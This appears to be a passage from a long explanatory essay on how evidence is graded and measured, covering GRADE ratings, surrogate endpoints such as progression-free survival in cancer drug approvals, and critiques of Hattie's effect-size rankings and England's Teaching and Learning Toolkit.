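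A doctor needs to know about one drug, and an average over thousands of studies of other treatments doesn't help much if the observational study of that drug may be far off in either direction. This is a reason to start observational evidence lower, but these figures don't show that the gap should be two levels, or that it should be the same for every observational study. In seven reviews where the observational studies had used propensity scores, a way of comparing patients who were equally likely to get the treatment, the ratio was 1.00 (0.86 to 1.17). In eleven reviews where they had not, it was 1.07 (1.03 to 1.11). The intervals overlap, so this is only a hint that better adjustment helps.

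Some reviewers now use a tool called ROBINS-I to judge the confounding in each observational study directly, instead of taking off a fixed two levels at the start. In principle, both methods should lead to the same final grade. But Guyatt and colleagues cite studies in which review teams often misused the first version of the tool and found it slow and hard to follow.

### When only the final level reaches the reader

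Toews and colleagues rated the certainty of their main result "low". They took off one level because many of the reviews had a risk of bias, and another because the reviews' results differed for unexplained reasons. Readers can disagree with either step. For example, someone who thinks the differences between reviews are the most interesting finding need not treat them as a defect.

A reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell why the evidence received that grade. Randomised evidence starts at high and can lose two levels in fourteen ways: one very serious problem with bias, inconsistency, indirectness or imprecision, or serious problems in any two of five areas, which are those four and publication bias. Observational evidence starts at low even when it has no faults. These cases call for different responses. Imprecise trials need more patients, biased trials need better methods, and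 a sound cohort study may need to be followed by a trial. Some readers will also take "low" to mean that the treatment probably does not work, although the grade refers to the evidence and not to the size of the benefit.

Reviewers who use GRADE therefore avoid the McNamara fallacy if they publish the whole assessment, but a guideline or news report that passes on only the level repeats it. GRADE's designers have tried to prevent this. According to summary points from the *BMJ*, reprinted by the health forum HIFA (2025), the summary tables in Core GRADE give the size of the effect, the grade and the reasons for rating up or down. But it is still easy to quote the one-word grade and omit the rest of the table, including its footnotes.

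How much a reader loses by seeing only the GRADE level, without the reasons for it, depends on the level. "High" has a fairly good record by itself, at least in the updated Cochrane reviews. For the lower levels, the reasons may be more useful than the rating itself. When Djulbegovic and colleagues ignored the levels and counted the kinds of limitation in each review, the share of results that stayed the same after the update fell from 93 percent with none to 75 percent with one, 68 percent with two and 62 percent with three.

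## Progression-free survival and other surrogate endpoints

Even when every trial of a drug is well run and the results agree, GRADE reviewers can mark the evidence down as indirect if the trials didn't measure the outcome patients care about. Usually the trials measured a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement used in place of that outcome. For example, a trial of a blood pressure drug can show lower pressure within weeks, whereas counting strokes takes years. But researchers have to show that changing the surrogate also changes the outcome.

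### The heart drugs in the CAST trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief. It first gave patients the drugs openly and then randomised those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate before the comparison began.

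Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the extra deaths were from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. These killed 43 patients on a drug and 16 on placebo.

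Goldstein and colleagues later found that CAST patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of an arrhythmia than those whose beats were hard to suppress. Easy suppression was probably a sign of a healthier heart. A doctor who saw only his own patients on the drugs would have seen that those who responded well lived longest, and might have concluded that the drugs were saving them.

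### What progression-free survival measures

The most disputed surrogate in cancer trials is progression-free survival (PFS), the time from randomisation until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Overall survival is the time until death from any cause.

Under the usual criteria, a radiologist adds up the diameters of selected tumours on a scan. The cancer counts as having progressed if the total is at least 20 percent and at least 5 millimetres above its lowest value so far, or if a new tumour has appeared. Suppose a patient's tumours measure 100 millimetres in total, shrink to 60 on treatment, and then grow to 72. The cancer has progressed by this definition, although the measured tumours are still smaller than at the start and the patient may feel no different. The criteria were not designed to predict survival.

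PFS gives an answer sooner, and often from fewer patients. Trials compare drugs by the hazard ratio (HR), which is the rate of events on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

events needed = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

Suppose a drug doubles the median time to progression from four months to eight, and patients in both groups then live for another twelve months. The hazard ratio for PFS is about 0.5, and a trial needs about 65 progressions or deaths to detect the difference. Median survival rises from 16 months to 20, a hazard ratio of about 0.8, which takes about 630 deaths to detect. Patients gain four months on either measure, but a trial of ordinary size would probably find a significant difference only in PFS. Broglio and Berry made this argument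 in 2009. It depends on the drug not shortening life after progression, which can't be tested in a trial that stops at progression.

Later treatment can also obscure a drug's effect on overall survival. When the cancer grows, patients in the control group may switch to the new drug, which is called crossover, and their survival then partly reflects that drug. This switch doesn't affect PFS, which has already been recorded by then.

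### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. In the E2100 trial, 722 women with advanced breast cancer received paclitaxel, a standard chemotherapy, with or without bevacizumab. Median PFS was 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 months without it. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with it and 25.2 months without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

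In February 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for this use. The agency can grant this type of approval based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company must then confirm the benefit in further trials. Two more trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, tested bevacizumab with other chemotherapies. The drug again delayed progression, but only by about one to three months, and neither trial showed longer survival. Bevacizumab also caused high blood pressure and, less often, serious bleeding and bowel perforations. The FDA revoked the breast cancer approval in November 2011, although the drug stayed on the market for other cancers.

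In 2013, Miles and colleagues pooled the three trials, which had 2,447 patients in total. Median PFS was 9.2 months with bevacizumab and 6.7 months without it, and median survival was 26.7 and 26.4 months. The hazard ratio for death was 0.97 (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.08). If median survival had also improved by two and a half months, the hazard ratio would have been about 0.91, which is inside that interval. The pooled data therefore rule out a large survival benefit but not a small one.

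The first trial of bevacizumab found a gain in PFS of almost six months, but the later trials found gains of about one to three months. Such a drop can happen with any endpoint, but the smaller gain in PFS also did not produce a detectable gain in overall survival. European regulators saw much the same data and kept the approval for use with paclitaxel. They disagreed with the FDA mainly about whether extra months without progression were a benefit in themselves.

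### The charge of the McNamara fallacy

The oncologists Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer invoked the McNamara fallacy to criticize progression-free survival (PFS) in *Progression-Free Survival: Meaningful or Simply Measurable?* (2012). They argued that a cancer drug should help patients live longer or better, and that delaying growth on a scan does not by itself do either. According to HemOnc Today's *Quest for clinically meaningful PFS benefit an ‘imperfect science’* (2014), Booth found that no trials from 1975 to 1984 used PFS as the primary endpoint, compared with 26 percent from 2005 to 2009. Booth and Eisenhauer also doubted that crossover hides real survival gains, pointing to paclitaxel for ovarian cancer, which lengthened survival in trials even though many patients in the control group later received it. They repeated their case with colleagues in *Progression-Free Survival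 Should Not Be Used as a Primary End Point* (2023).

Kay (1983), a coordinator of British leukaemia trials, had made a similar complaint decades earlier without using McNamara's name. *Planning and comparisons in clinical trials* warned that researchers would give "measurables" more importance than "unmeasurables". Kay asked how anyone could assess the misery of a child on treatment for leukaemia, or weigh a life saved against damage to the brain. He wanted reports to stress these effects according to their importance, even if that meant moving the main statistical analysis to an appendix.

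The charge of measuring whatever is easiest fits PFS only in part. Survival is easier to measure, because anyone can check a date of death, while two radiologists may disagree about a scan. Oncologists choose PFS because it gives results sooner. The fallacy begins when someone reports a delay in progression as though it were a longer or better life. Kay's complaint applies to survival too, since a trial that counts only deaths also leaves out the misery of treatment.

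### How researchers validate a surrogate

Patients whose cancer progresses late usually live longer, partly because less aggressive cancers grow and kill more slowly whatever the treatment. This correlation would exist even if no drug had ever lengthened anyone's life. CAST shows the same problem, since patients whose arrhythmias were suppressed were more likely to survive, even though the drugs used to suppress them increased deaths.

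Validation therefore requires a second test, as *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* (2025) explains: researchers must look at whole trials as well as individual patients. They collect randomised trials that measured both endpoints, and plot each trial as one point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on survival along the other. They then fit a line:

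ln(HR for survival) = *a* + *b* × ln(HR for the surrogate) + error

The correlation, *R*, measures how closely the points follow the line. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) reports the cut-offs set by the German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. The institute classes a surrogate as highly reliable if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for *R* lies at 0.85 or above, invalid if the whole interval lies at 0.70 or below, and uncertain otherwise.

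*Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026) applied this method to patients with advanced prostate cancer. The main analysis covered ten trials and gave an *R*² of 0.78, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.90. Taking square roots gives an interval for *R* of about 0.73 to 0.95, so the surrogate falls in the middle category. Ten trials are too few to show whether the surrogate is excellent or mediocre.

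A surrogate that predicts survival only moderately well may still be useful if the effect on it is large enough. Researchers calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the weakest effect on the surrogate that would let them predict some gain in survival with confidence. In the prostate cancer trials, it was a hazard ratio of 0.83. Suppose a new drug of the same kind has a hazard ratio for progression of 0.70, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.80. The whole interval is below 0.83, so a survival gain is likely. If the interval ran from 0.60 to 0.90, it would extend above the threshold, and researchers could not confidently predict a gain. Even when they can predict one, they learn little about its size.

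The line also applies only to treatments similar to those used to draw it. A drug that slows tumours in the usual way but damages the heart could lie far from the line, and the PFS results would not reveal this. For this reason, the 2026 paper on prostate cancer treatment that reports the German cut-offs recommends validating a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each stage of treatment.

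### How many approvals rest on untested surrogates

Regulators have often accepted surrogates that nobody had validated in this way. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* (2026) cites 15 surrogacy analyses by the FDA, only one of which found a strong association across trials. It also cites a study of 194 US cancer drug approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. In a third of these approvals, the FDA was accepting the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. It can have had little record of how well those surrogates worked there, though this does not prove that they were bad. More than half of the 194 were regular approvals, which do not carry the same duty to confirm the benefit afterwards as accelerated approvals do.

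Surrogates are now the normal basis for approval. They supported 71 percent of US cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2022, according to figures cited in the rectal cancer review. A July 2026 study in *JAMA* examined 385 US approvals from 2006 to 2025. Most were regular approvals that expanded a drug's uses based on a surrogate, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

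Researchers have also followed drugs after approval. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) covered 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up:

| Result in confirmatory trials | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 (43 percent) |
| No improvement in either | 19 (41 percent) |
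| No results yet | 7 (15 percent) |

The FDA nevertheless converted 63 percent of the 46 to regular approval, according to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). In a slightly larger set of 48 conversions, 29 relied on surrogates again, so a drug can both enter and stay on the market on surrogate evidence.

Some of the 19 drugs with no demonstrated improvement may work. A confirmatory trial, like the original, can record too few deaths to detect a real gain in survival. But the surrogate results had been taken to predict a benefit, and five years later neither doctors nor patients could tell whether the drugs had provided one.

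### The case for surrogates

Patients who are dying of cancer may not be able to wait for survival data. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the benefit of early access for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over. It covered 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients got a drug during the early-access period and together gained an estimated 76,000 years of life.

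The benefit was substantial but very unevenly spread. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68 percent of it. Only 45 percent of patients received a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival gain, and 17 percent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained overall and $4.5 million per year gained for breast cancer. The estimate of the benefit could be too low, because Naci and colleagues counted gains only where the survival difference was statistically significant, which leaves out smaller real gains. It could also be too high, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, they assigned it to one with a survival benefit.

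How much time surrogates save is also in dispute. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that using them shortened trials by about eleven months. That is a small part of a drug's development time, but many patients with advanced lung cancer would not live that long.

A second defence is that PFS matters in its own right. OncLive's *Is It Time to Formally Recognize That PFS Is More Than a Surrogate End Point* objects to critics who treat it only as a possible substitute for survival. A growing tumour can press on the spinal cord or block the bowel, and progression often means moving to a harsher treatment. In such cases, a delay is worth having even if the patient lives no longer. Researchers can test this defence by asking patients how they feel. In 2018, Kovic and colleagues analysed 38 trials with about 14,000 patients and found no significant association between a drug's effect on PFS and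 its effect on quality of life. The defence may hold for particular cancers, but as a general rule it lacks evidence.

Whether PFS is an acceptable endpoint also depends on how long patients live. The oncologist Ian Tannock rejects it for pancreatic cancer, where median survival is about a year and researchers can wait to measure overall survival. He accepts that trials need an earlier endpoint when patients live for many years.

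For some surrogates, treatment effects on the surrogate have closely tracked effects on survival across trials. Sargent and colleagues compared disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, with overall survival in 18 trials of almost 21,000 patients who had had surgery for colon cancer. The correlation between treatment effects on the two measures was 0.92. In 2017, Xie and colleagues found that in prostate cancer that had not yet spread, effects on the time until it spread or the patient died accounted for 92 percent of the variation in effects on survival. Both surrogates record the return or spread of a cancer that might have been cured, which is much more serious than 12 millimetres of growth in a cancer that has already spread.

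On average, drugs that delay progression seem to lengthen life. *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)* (2026) pooled 241 randomised trials behind Swiss approvals. The drugs cut the risk of progression or recurrence by 45 percent and the risk of death by 24 percent. In the smaller group of trials with enough data, the median gains were 3.5 months in progression-free survival and 2.4 months in overall survival. A patient who hears only "45 percent" may expect a much larger gain. The averages also leave out drugs that failed to win approval.

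### The FDA's guidance on overall survival

In August 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials*. It recommends overall survival as the primary endpoint when feasible, especially in cancers that kill quickly. Otherwise, companies may use PFS or another early endpoint, but every randomised trial should include a plan, made in advance, to check whether the drug shortens life. The FDA notes that some drugs have shrunk tumours or slowed their growth, but their toxicity outweighed the benefit, much as in CAST. The FDA's list of oncology guidance, which runs to May 2026, still shows it as a draft.

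Ruling out harm can require observing almost as many deaths as proving a benefit. With 100 deaths split evenly between two groups, the estimated hazard ratio is 1.0, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.48, so the drug might be raising the risk of death by nearly half. Ruling out a 20 percent increase would require about 460 deaths. The FDA lets companies propose and justify their own threshold for harm, and accepts that some uncertainty may remain even after long follow-up.

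The oncologist Bishal Gyawali, quoted in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, welcomed the emphasis on survival but asked whether the FDA meant survival as a test of safety or of efficacy. A drug that has no effect on survival would pass a safety test. Others thought the draft too strict, and Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival*, reports that some commenters wanted more freedom to choose endpoints.

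In November 2026 the FDA refused to approve ivonescimab, a drug for lung cancer, because it had not shown a significant gain in survival. OncLive's *FDA Issues CRL to Ivonescimab Plus Chemo* (2026) gives the results of the trial, in which 438 patients received chemotherapy with either ivonescimab or a placebo:

| | Ivonescimab | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
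| Median PFS | 6.8 months | 4.4 months | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.66) |
| Median survival | 16.8 months | 14.0 months | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.01) |

The *p*-value for survival was 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. With longer follow-up, the hazard ratio was 0.78 and the *p*-value 0.033, but FDA guidance treats analyses not planned in advance as exploratory. Serious side effects were nearly twice as common with ivonescimab (28 percent against 15 percent). Leighl replied that the survival difference is real and that the later analysis is the stronger one (*Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab*, 2026). Ivonescimab had already lengthened survival compared with the drug Keytruda in a different lung cancer trial, Gardner reported in September 2026 (*Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit*).

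In the same week, the FDA approved giredestrant with everolimus for a form of advanced breast cancer. According to OncLive's *The OncFive* (2026), the combination doubled median PFS. The two decisions are compatible with the guidance, since patients with this kind of breast cancer usually live longer, and survival data take longer to collect.

The FDA had good reason not to accept the PFS result for ivonescimab as proof that the drug extends survival. But the survival result was weak evidence that it doesn't. The estimated gain in survival, 2.8 months, was slightly larger than the gain in PFS. A trial would need about 565 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.79, by the formula given earlier, and this one had only 438 patients.

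## Ranking teaching methods by effect size

Cancer trials have a common unit, because a month of survival is the same length in every hospital. School tests do not. If one trial tests reading out of 40 and another tests algebra out of 100, a headteacher with money for one programme can't compare the gains directly. Researchers therefore convert the results to a standardised effect size, written *d*:

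*d* = (average score with the programme − average score without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around their average. Suppose a programme raises maths scores by 5 points. In a trial covering a whole year group, the standard deviation might be 15, so *d* is 5/15, or 0.33. In a trial within one ability set, where pupils are more alike, it might be 10, so *d* is 0.50. The programme and the gain are the same, but only the second trial passes 0.40, the best-known benchmark for a worthwhile effect.

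Researchers also differ over which pupils' scores to use for the standard deviation. The mathematics educator Adrian Simpson, in *Princesses are bigger than Elephants*, describes a 1971 trial in which Canadian pupils who did homework on fractions averaged 22.29 marks and pupils who did none averaged 21.21. Dividing the difference by the comparison group's standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.37, and pooling the two groups' standard deviations gives 0.44, so the analyst's choice determines whether the trial falls below or above the benchmark.

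### Hattie's ranking

The benchmark comes from *Visible Learning* (2009) by John Hattie, an education researcher from New Zealand. Hattie collected more than 800 meta-analyses of what affects pupils' achievement, sorted them into 138 influences, calculated an average effect size for each and ranked them. The list is based on 52,637 studies, according to Myburgh's *Critique of Peer-reviewed Articles on John Hattie’s Use of Meta-Analysis in Education* (2016). Hattie published a sequel in March 2023, when the database covered more than 350 influences.

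Johnson and Janzen (2023), in *Leading the Blind*, worked out how Hattie arrived at the figure for homework. He had used five meta-analyses and taken a simple average:

(0.36 + 0.21 + 0.39 + 0.21 + 0.28) / 5 = 0.29

The smallest of the five meta-analyses covered 15 studies and the largest 77, but each counted equally. The result ranked homework 88th. Hattie's book also gives separate figures of 0.15 for elementary schools and 0.64 for high schools, and the high-school figure alone would have ranked 17th. The head of a secondary school who looked only at the list would have thought homework was much less effective for their students than the high-school figure suggests.

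Hattie called 0.40 the "hinge point" and placed larger effects in a "zone of desired effects". The figure is the average of all the effects in the list, so it represents a typical result in this literature. Comparing a programme's effect with that average isn't enough to determine whether the programme is worth paying for, because a cheap programme with an effect of 0.20 may be a better purchase than an expensive one with an effect of 0.45.

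The book also contained a mathematical mistake. To make effect sizes easier to grasp, Hattie gave the probability that a random pupil from the programme group would outscore a random pupil from the comparison group. The correct method is to divide *d* by √2 and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution. For homework, 0.29/√2 is 0.21, which corresponds to a probability of 58 percent. Hattie left out the last step and printed 21 percent. A programme with no effect would give 50 percent, so the printed figure would mean that homework did harm. For other influences, the same mistake produced probabilities below zero or above 100 percent. The Norwegian researcher Arne Kåre Topphol pointed it out in 2011. The mistake did not affect the ranking, which used *d* itself, but anyone who compared the probabilities with the effect sizes beside them would have seen that they were wrong.

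### Months of progress

England has a similar list, the Teaching and Learning Toolkit. It began in 2011 as advice on how to spend the Pupil Premium, extra government money for schools with disadvantaged pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity with a £125 million government endowment, took it over that year. The foundation converts the average effect size of each approach into months of additional progress. It also rates the cost on a five-point scale and the strength of the evidence with up to five padlocks. The foundation's *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023) lists feedback to pupils at six months of additional progress, with very low cost and moderate evidence.

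Hattie also converts effect sizes into time, equating 0.40 with a year of learning. The blog post *It’s time we changed*, which calls such conversions "seriously flawed", sets his figure beside the foundation's table. They differ by a factor of more than two:

| Effect size | Hattie's year, scaled in proportion | Foundation's table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.5 months | 2 months |
| 0.29 | 9 months | 4 months |
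| 0.40 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 0.64 | 19 months | 8 months |

No single conversion can be right for all pupils, because pupils of different ages learn at different speeds and so take different amounts of time to gain one standard deviation. Higgins, Katsipataki and colleagues (2022), who compile the toolkit at Durham University, concede this in *The Teaching and Learning Toolkit*. They call the conversion "problematic" but defend it as easy to understand, and they think a rough number of months may mislead less than an effect size given to two decimal places. That is reasonable, but a teacher who reads "five months" cannot tell that another widely used scale would have given a year.

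### How study design moves an effect size

Simpson, who also works at Durham, is the most thorough critic of both lists. He argues that an effect size describes a whole study, and the teaching method is only one part of it. He compares the rankings to judging size by how much of a photograph something fills, which would make princesses seem bigger than elephants because photographers stand closer to them.

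The effect size depends partly on what the comparison group does. In a trial of Catch Up Numeracy, a programme of one-to-one teaching, the effect size was 0.21 against pupils who had only normal lessons. It was about −0.05 against pupils who had the same amount of one-to-one help with other material. Together, the two figures suggest that the individual attention helped and the special curriculum added nothing. An average of the two would hide this. Simpson cites a review of frequent testing that shows the same pattern, with an average effect of 0.56 against no tests and 0.07 against two or more tests a term.

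The range of pupils also changes the effect size, as in the example of the 5-point gain. Simpson, in *The misdirection of public policy*, simulated a programme with an effect size of 0.5 across a year group, then divided the pupils into four ability sets using an earlier test. Every pupil's gain stayed the same, but the average effect size rose to about 0.65 in the top and bottom sets and 0.7 in the middle two. Analysts can correct for this if they know enough about the pupils, but Simpson found no sign that the reviews behind the rankings included this correction.

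The choice of test can change the effect size most of all. Simpson, in *Separating arguments from conclusions*, imagines teaching half of a class that "oktatás" is Hungarian for "education" and then asking everyone to translate ten Hungarian words. Nearly all the taught pupils score one and nearly all the others score zero. The standard deviation within each group is close to zero, so the effect size is enormous. If the test is multiple choice with four options, guessing spreads out the scores and the effect size falls to about 0.6. With twenty multiple-choice questions instead of ten, it falls to about 0.4, even though the taught pupils have still learned the same one word.

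Effect sizes in real trials vary less, but still enough to change a decision. A trial of REACH, a reading programme, found an effect size of 0.33 on one general reading test, 0.17 for reading accuracy and −0.08 for comprehension. On the foundation's scale, these are equivalent to four months' progress, two months' progress and one month lost.

These differences would cancel out over many studies only if each field had a similar mix of designs. Simpson counted the tests in several reviews and found that only 9 of 68 effect sizes for feedback came from standard tests, compared with 37 of 39 for early years programmes. Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin had found, across 645 studies, that effects were about twice as large on tests designed by the researchers as on standard tests. Suppose feedback and early years programmes were equally good, each with an effect of 0.2 on standard tests and 0.4 on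 researchers' own tests. With those mixes of tests, the averages would be 0.37 for feedback and 0.21 for early years, or five months against three.

Comparison groups differ between fields as well. Laboratory researchers can withhold feedback from half their volunteers, but a school can't leave half its classes with no response to bad behaviour. Studies of behaviour programmes therefore compare one response with another, which makes their effects look smaller.

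Simpson concludes that the lists rank how easily researchers can get a clear result in each field, and that effect sizes should have no part in policy. His evidence shows that study design could produce much of a ranking, but he does not measure how much it contributes to the actual rankings. His conclusion about policy is also too broad, because he accepts that effect sizes can be compared when the pupils, the test and the comparison group are the same. A headteacher could learn something useful from the two results for Catch Up Numeracy.

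### Hattie's critics and his replies

Slavin, who directed an education research centre at Johns Hopkins University, objected to the studies that went into the averages. In *John Hattie Is Still ‘Wrong’*, Slavin (2018) wrote that a meta-analysis "cannot be any better than the studies it contains", and he thought that Hattie had to defend those studies one by one. One meta-analysis behind the figure for feedback, published by Rummel and Feinberg in 1988, tested a theory that rewards put people off activities they already enjoy. It counted results that fitted the theory as positive, so its effect size of +0.60 recorded a harmful effect, but Hattie's list counted it as a benefit.

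In *John Hattie Isn't Wrong. You Are Misusing His Research* (DeWitt, 2018), a defence by a trainer who works with him, Hattie replied that he had criticised weak meta-analyses and had introduced a measure of confidence in them. He also argued that a study's quality rarely affects its result, and that researchers should check whether it does before excluding the study. Checking is sensible, but design can matter a great deal, since effects doubled when researchers used their own tests. Critics from Massey University in New Zealand also pointed to a review of charter schools in which the schools' apparent advantage shrank significantly once the weaker studies were dropped.

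Another problem, raised by a commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), is that Hattie averages before-and-after studies with controlled ones. The effect measured in a before-and-after study includes what pupils would have learned without the method, while a controlled study subtracts most of that. Hattie says in *Interpreting Education Research and Effect Sizes* (Kraft and Hattie, 2021) that both designs average 0.40 across his database. Mixing them within a single influence is still unsafe, because one influence may rest mostly on before-and-after studies and another on controlled trials.

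Combining before-and-after studies with controlled trials also undermines Hattie's hinge point of 0.40. According to Slavin, Hattie discounted effects below 0.40 because teachers produce that much in an ordinary year. This makes sense for before-and-after studies. But in a controlled trial, the comparison group also gets an ordinary year of teaching, so an effect of 0.20 is a gain beyond what that year produces.

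Matthew Kraft, an education economist at Brown University, tested the hinge against almost 2,000 effect sizes from randomised trials that used standardised achievement tests. Only 13 percent reached 0.40. He proposed calling effects below 0.05 small, those from 0.05 to 0.20 medium and anything above 0.20 large, but only for studies that can establish cause and effect. Hattie replied that these benchmarks suit randomised trials and that effects also depend on what researchers measure and when, which Kraft accepted.

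Kraft suspected that many figures in Hattie's list were correlations. In one version of the list, classroom discussion ranked 15th of 252 influences and summer school 177th. Classroom discussion is more common in well-funded schools with high-achieving pupils, whereas summer schools mostly take pupils who are struggling. Much of the gap could therefore come from differences between the pupils, the same confounding that misled doctors about hormone therapy.

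Hattie told Kraft that the most common misuse of his book was to treat the ranking as its main message. He said he had added it as an appendix at the last minute and had since discouraged people from chasing the top influences and ignoring the rest. The book makes this hard to fully accept. On page 3, as quoted by the critical blog page *Hattie's Claims*, Hattie promises a method by which innovations "can be ranked from very positive to very negative". He has also used single effect sizes to dismiss whole policies. WOSU Public Media (2015) quoted him calling the effect of charter schools "a minuscule .07", which would count as medium by Kraft's benchmarks if the studies behind it show cause and effect.

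But Hattie considers what lies behind the averages more often than his critics suggest. DeWitt points to a later book that Hattie wrote with two colleagues, which recommends problem-based learning under the right conditions even though its effect size was well below the hinge. They write that it works badly for pupils who don't yet know enough about the subject. In an interview with the podcaster Ollie Lovell, Hattie complained that critics look only at the effect sizes and forget the twenty years he spent working out what lay behind them.

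Myburgh, who ran a school, offers a more independent defence. He argues that unpublished studies and poor research distort every kind of review, and that meta-analysis exposes bad studies more often than other methods do. This is a fair defence of meta-analysis, but it is less convincing as a defence of averaging hundreds of meta-analyses, which makes the individual studies harder to see. He also thinks the ranking is probably safe from publication bias, based on a calculation of how many unpublished studies it would take to overturn a result. Higgins and colleagues cite advice to abandon that calculation because it often conflicts with other checks. Myburgh agrees with the critics that Hattie should have been more open about the studies of homework and class size.

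### What schools and governments did with the lists

The British government made the foundation its official centre for evidence on schools, and a 2016 white paper recommended the toolkit to teachers as a guide to what works. Schools were meant to use it to decide how to spend a budget that Simpson puts at £2.5 billion. In annual surveys, the share of school leaders who said they consulted the toolkit when planning their Pupil Premium spending rose from 11 percent in 2012 to 69 percent in 2021. The foundation's partners have since produced versions for Australia, Latin America, Spain, the Middle East and parts of Africa. In Australia, one scholar called Hattie's work the "dominant feature" of how educational leaders talk. Hattie's work is also a business, with certifications that Johnson and Janzen found on sale at $2,750 a seat.

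Schools may consult the toolkit without following it. English schools have to publish how they spend the Pupil Premium, and Higgins and colleagues admit that they do not know whether schools use the toolkit to choose an approach or to justify one they have already chosen. If schools use it to justify earlier choices, it may have done little harm or good to teaching.

### The rebuilt toolkit

The first toolkit, like Hattie's list, averaged meta-analyses, and it had many of the same weaknesses. Each meta-analysis had its own rules for including studies, and some studies may have been counted twice. In 2021 the Durham team replaced it with a version built from more than 2,500 individual studies. Every study had to have a comparison group, and the team took one main result from each, preferring standardised tests to tests researchers had written themselves. They also recorded each study's design,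 subject and pupils' ages, so readers can see what kinds of studies produced the average.

These changes upset the old ranking only in places, which suggests that it was not mostly a product of study design. Ten approaches went up, ten stayed the same, five went down and three lost their rating for lack of evidence. Most moved by no more than a month. Feedback fell furthest, from eight months to six, as Simpson's argument implies for a field that relied on researchers' own tests. Teaching assistants rose most. Schools Week's *Re-introducing the teaching and learning toolkit* traces their rating from zero in the first edition to one month and then to four, so a school that had cut its assistants because of the first figure would have had reason to regret it.

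This is only a partial test of Simpson's argument. The new version still combines studies in which the comparison group had normal lessons with others in which it had a rival programme or no equivalent teaching, and fields still differ in the pupils they study. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled whether effect sizes can be used to compare approaches at all. They also report that results vary more within an approach than between approaches. Real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for 72 to 99 percent of the variation within each approach. A school that picks the approach with the higher average may therefore easily get the worse result.

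Since May 2025, the Education Endowment Foundation has aimed to update its evidence on each approach every year. Its *EEF launches comprehensive updates to ten strands* reports that 107 new studies raised the estimate for metacognition, which means teaching pupils to plan and monitor their own learning, from seven months to eight. The foundation still has critics, including France (2026), whose *The Education Endowment Foundation Toolkit* finds faults in how it reviewed the evidence on behaviour programmes.

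### Do the extra ratings help?

Hattie ranks teaching methods by effect size alone, while the toolkit also rates their cost and the strength of the evidence, and these extra ratings can change a decision. One-to-one tuition and peer tutoring, in which pupils teach each other, are both rated at five months of progress in the 2023 guide, but tuition costs much more. Homework in secondary schools is also rated at five months, but on very weak evidence. The foundation does not add the three ratings together, so each school decides how much cost and certainty matter. This avoids a problem with quality scores for trials, where changing the weights can reverse the ranking.

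The padlocks do not show whether two approaches can be compared fairly. An approach starts with one padlock if 11 to 39 studies qualify and with five if 120 or more do. It then loses padlocks if, for example, too few of the studies are recent, randomised or independently evaluated, or if their results differ for no clear reason. It does not lose any because its studies used different tests, pupils or comparison groups from those of other approaches. A low rating can therefore be a reason to distrust the number of months for homework, but even five padlocks on both homework and feedback would not answer Simpson's main objection, which was that comparing the two may be unfair.

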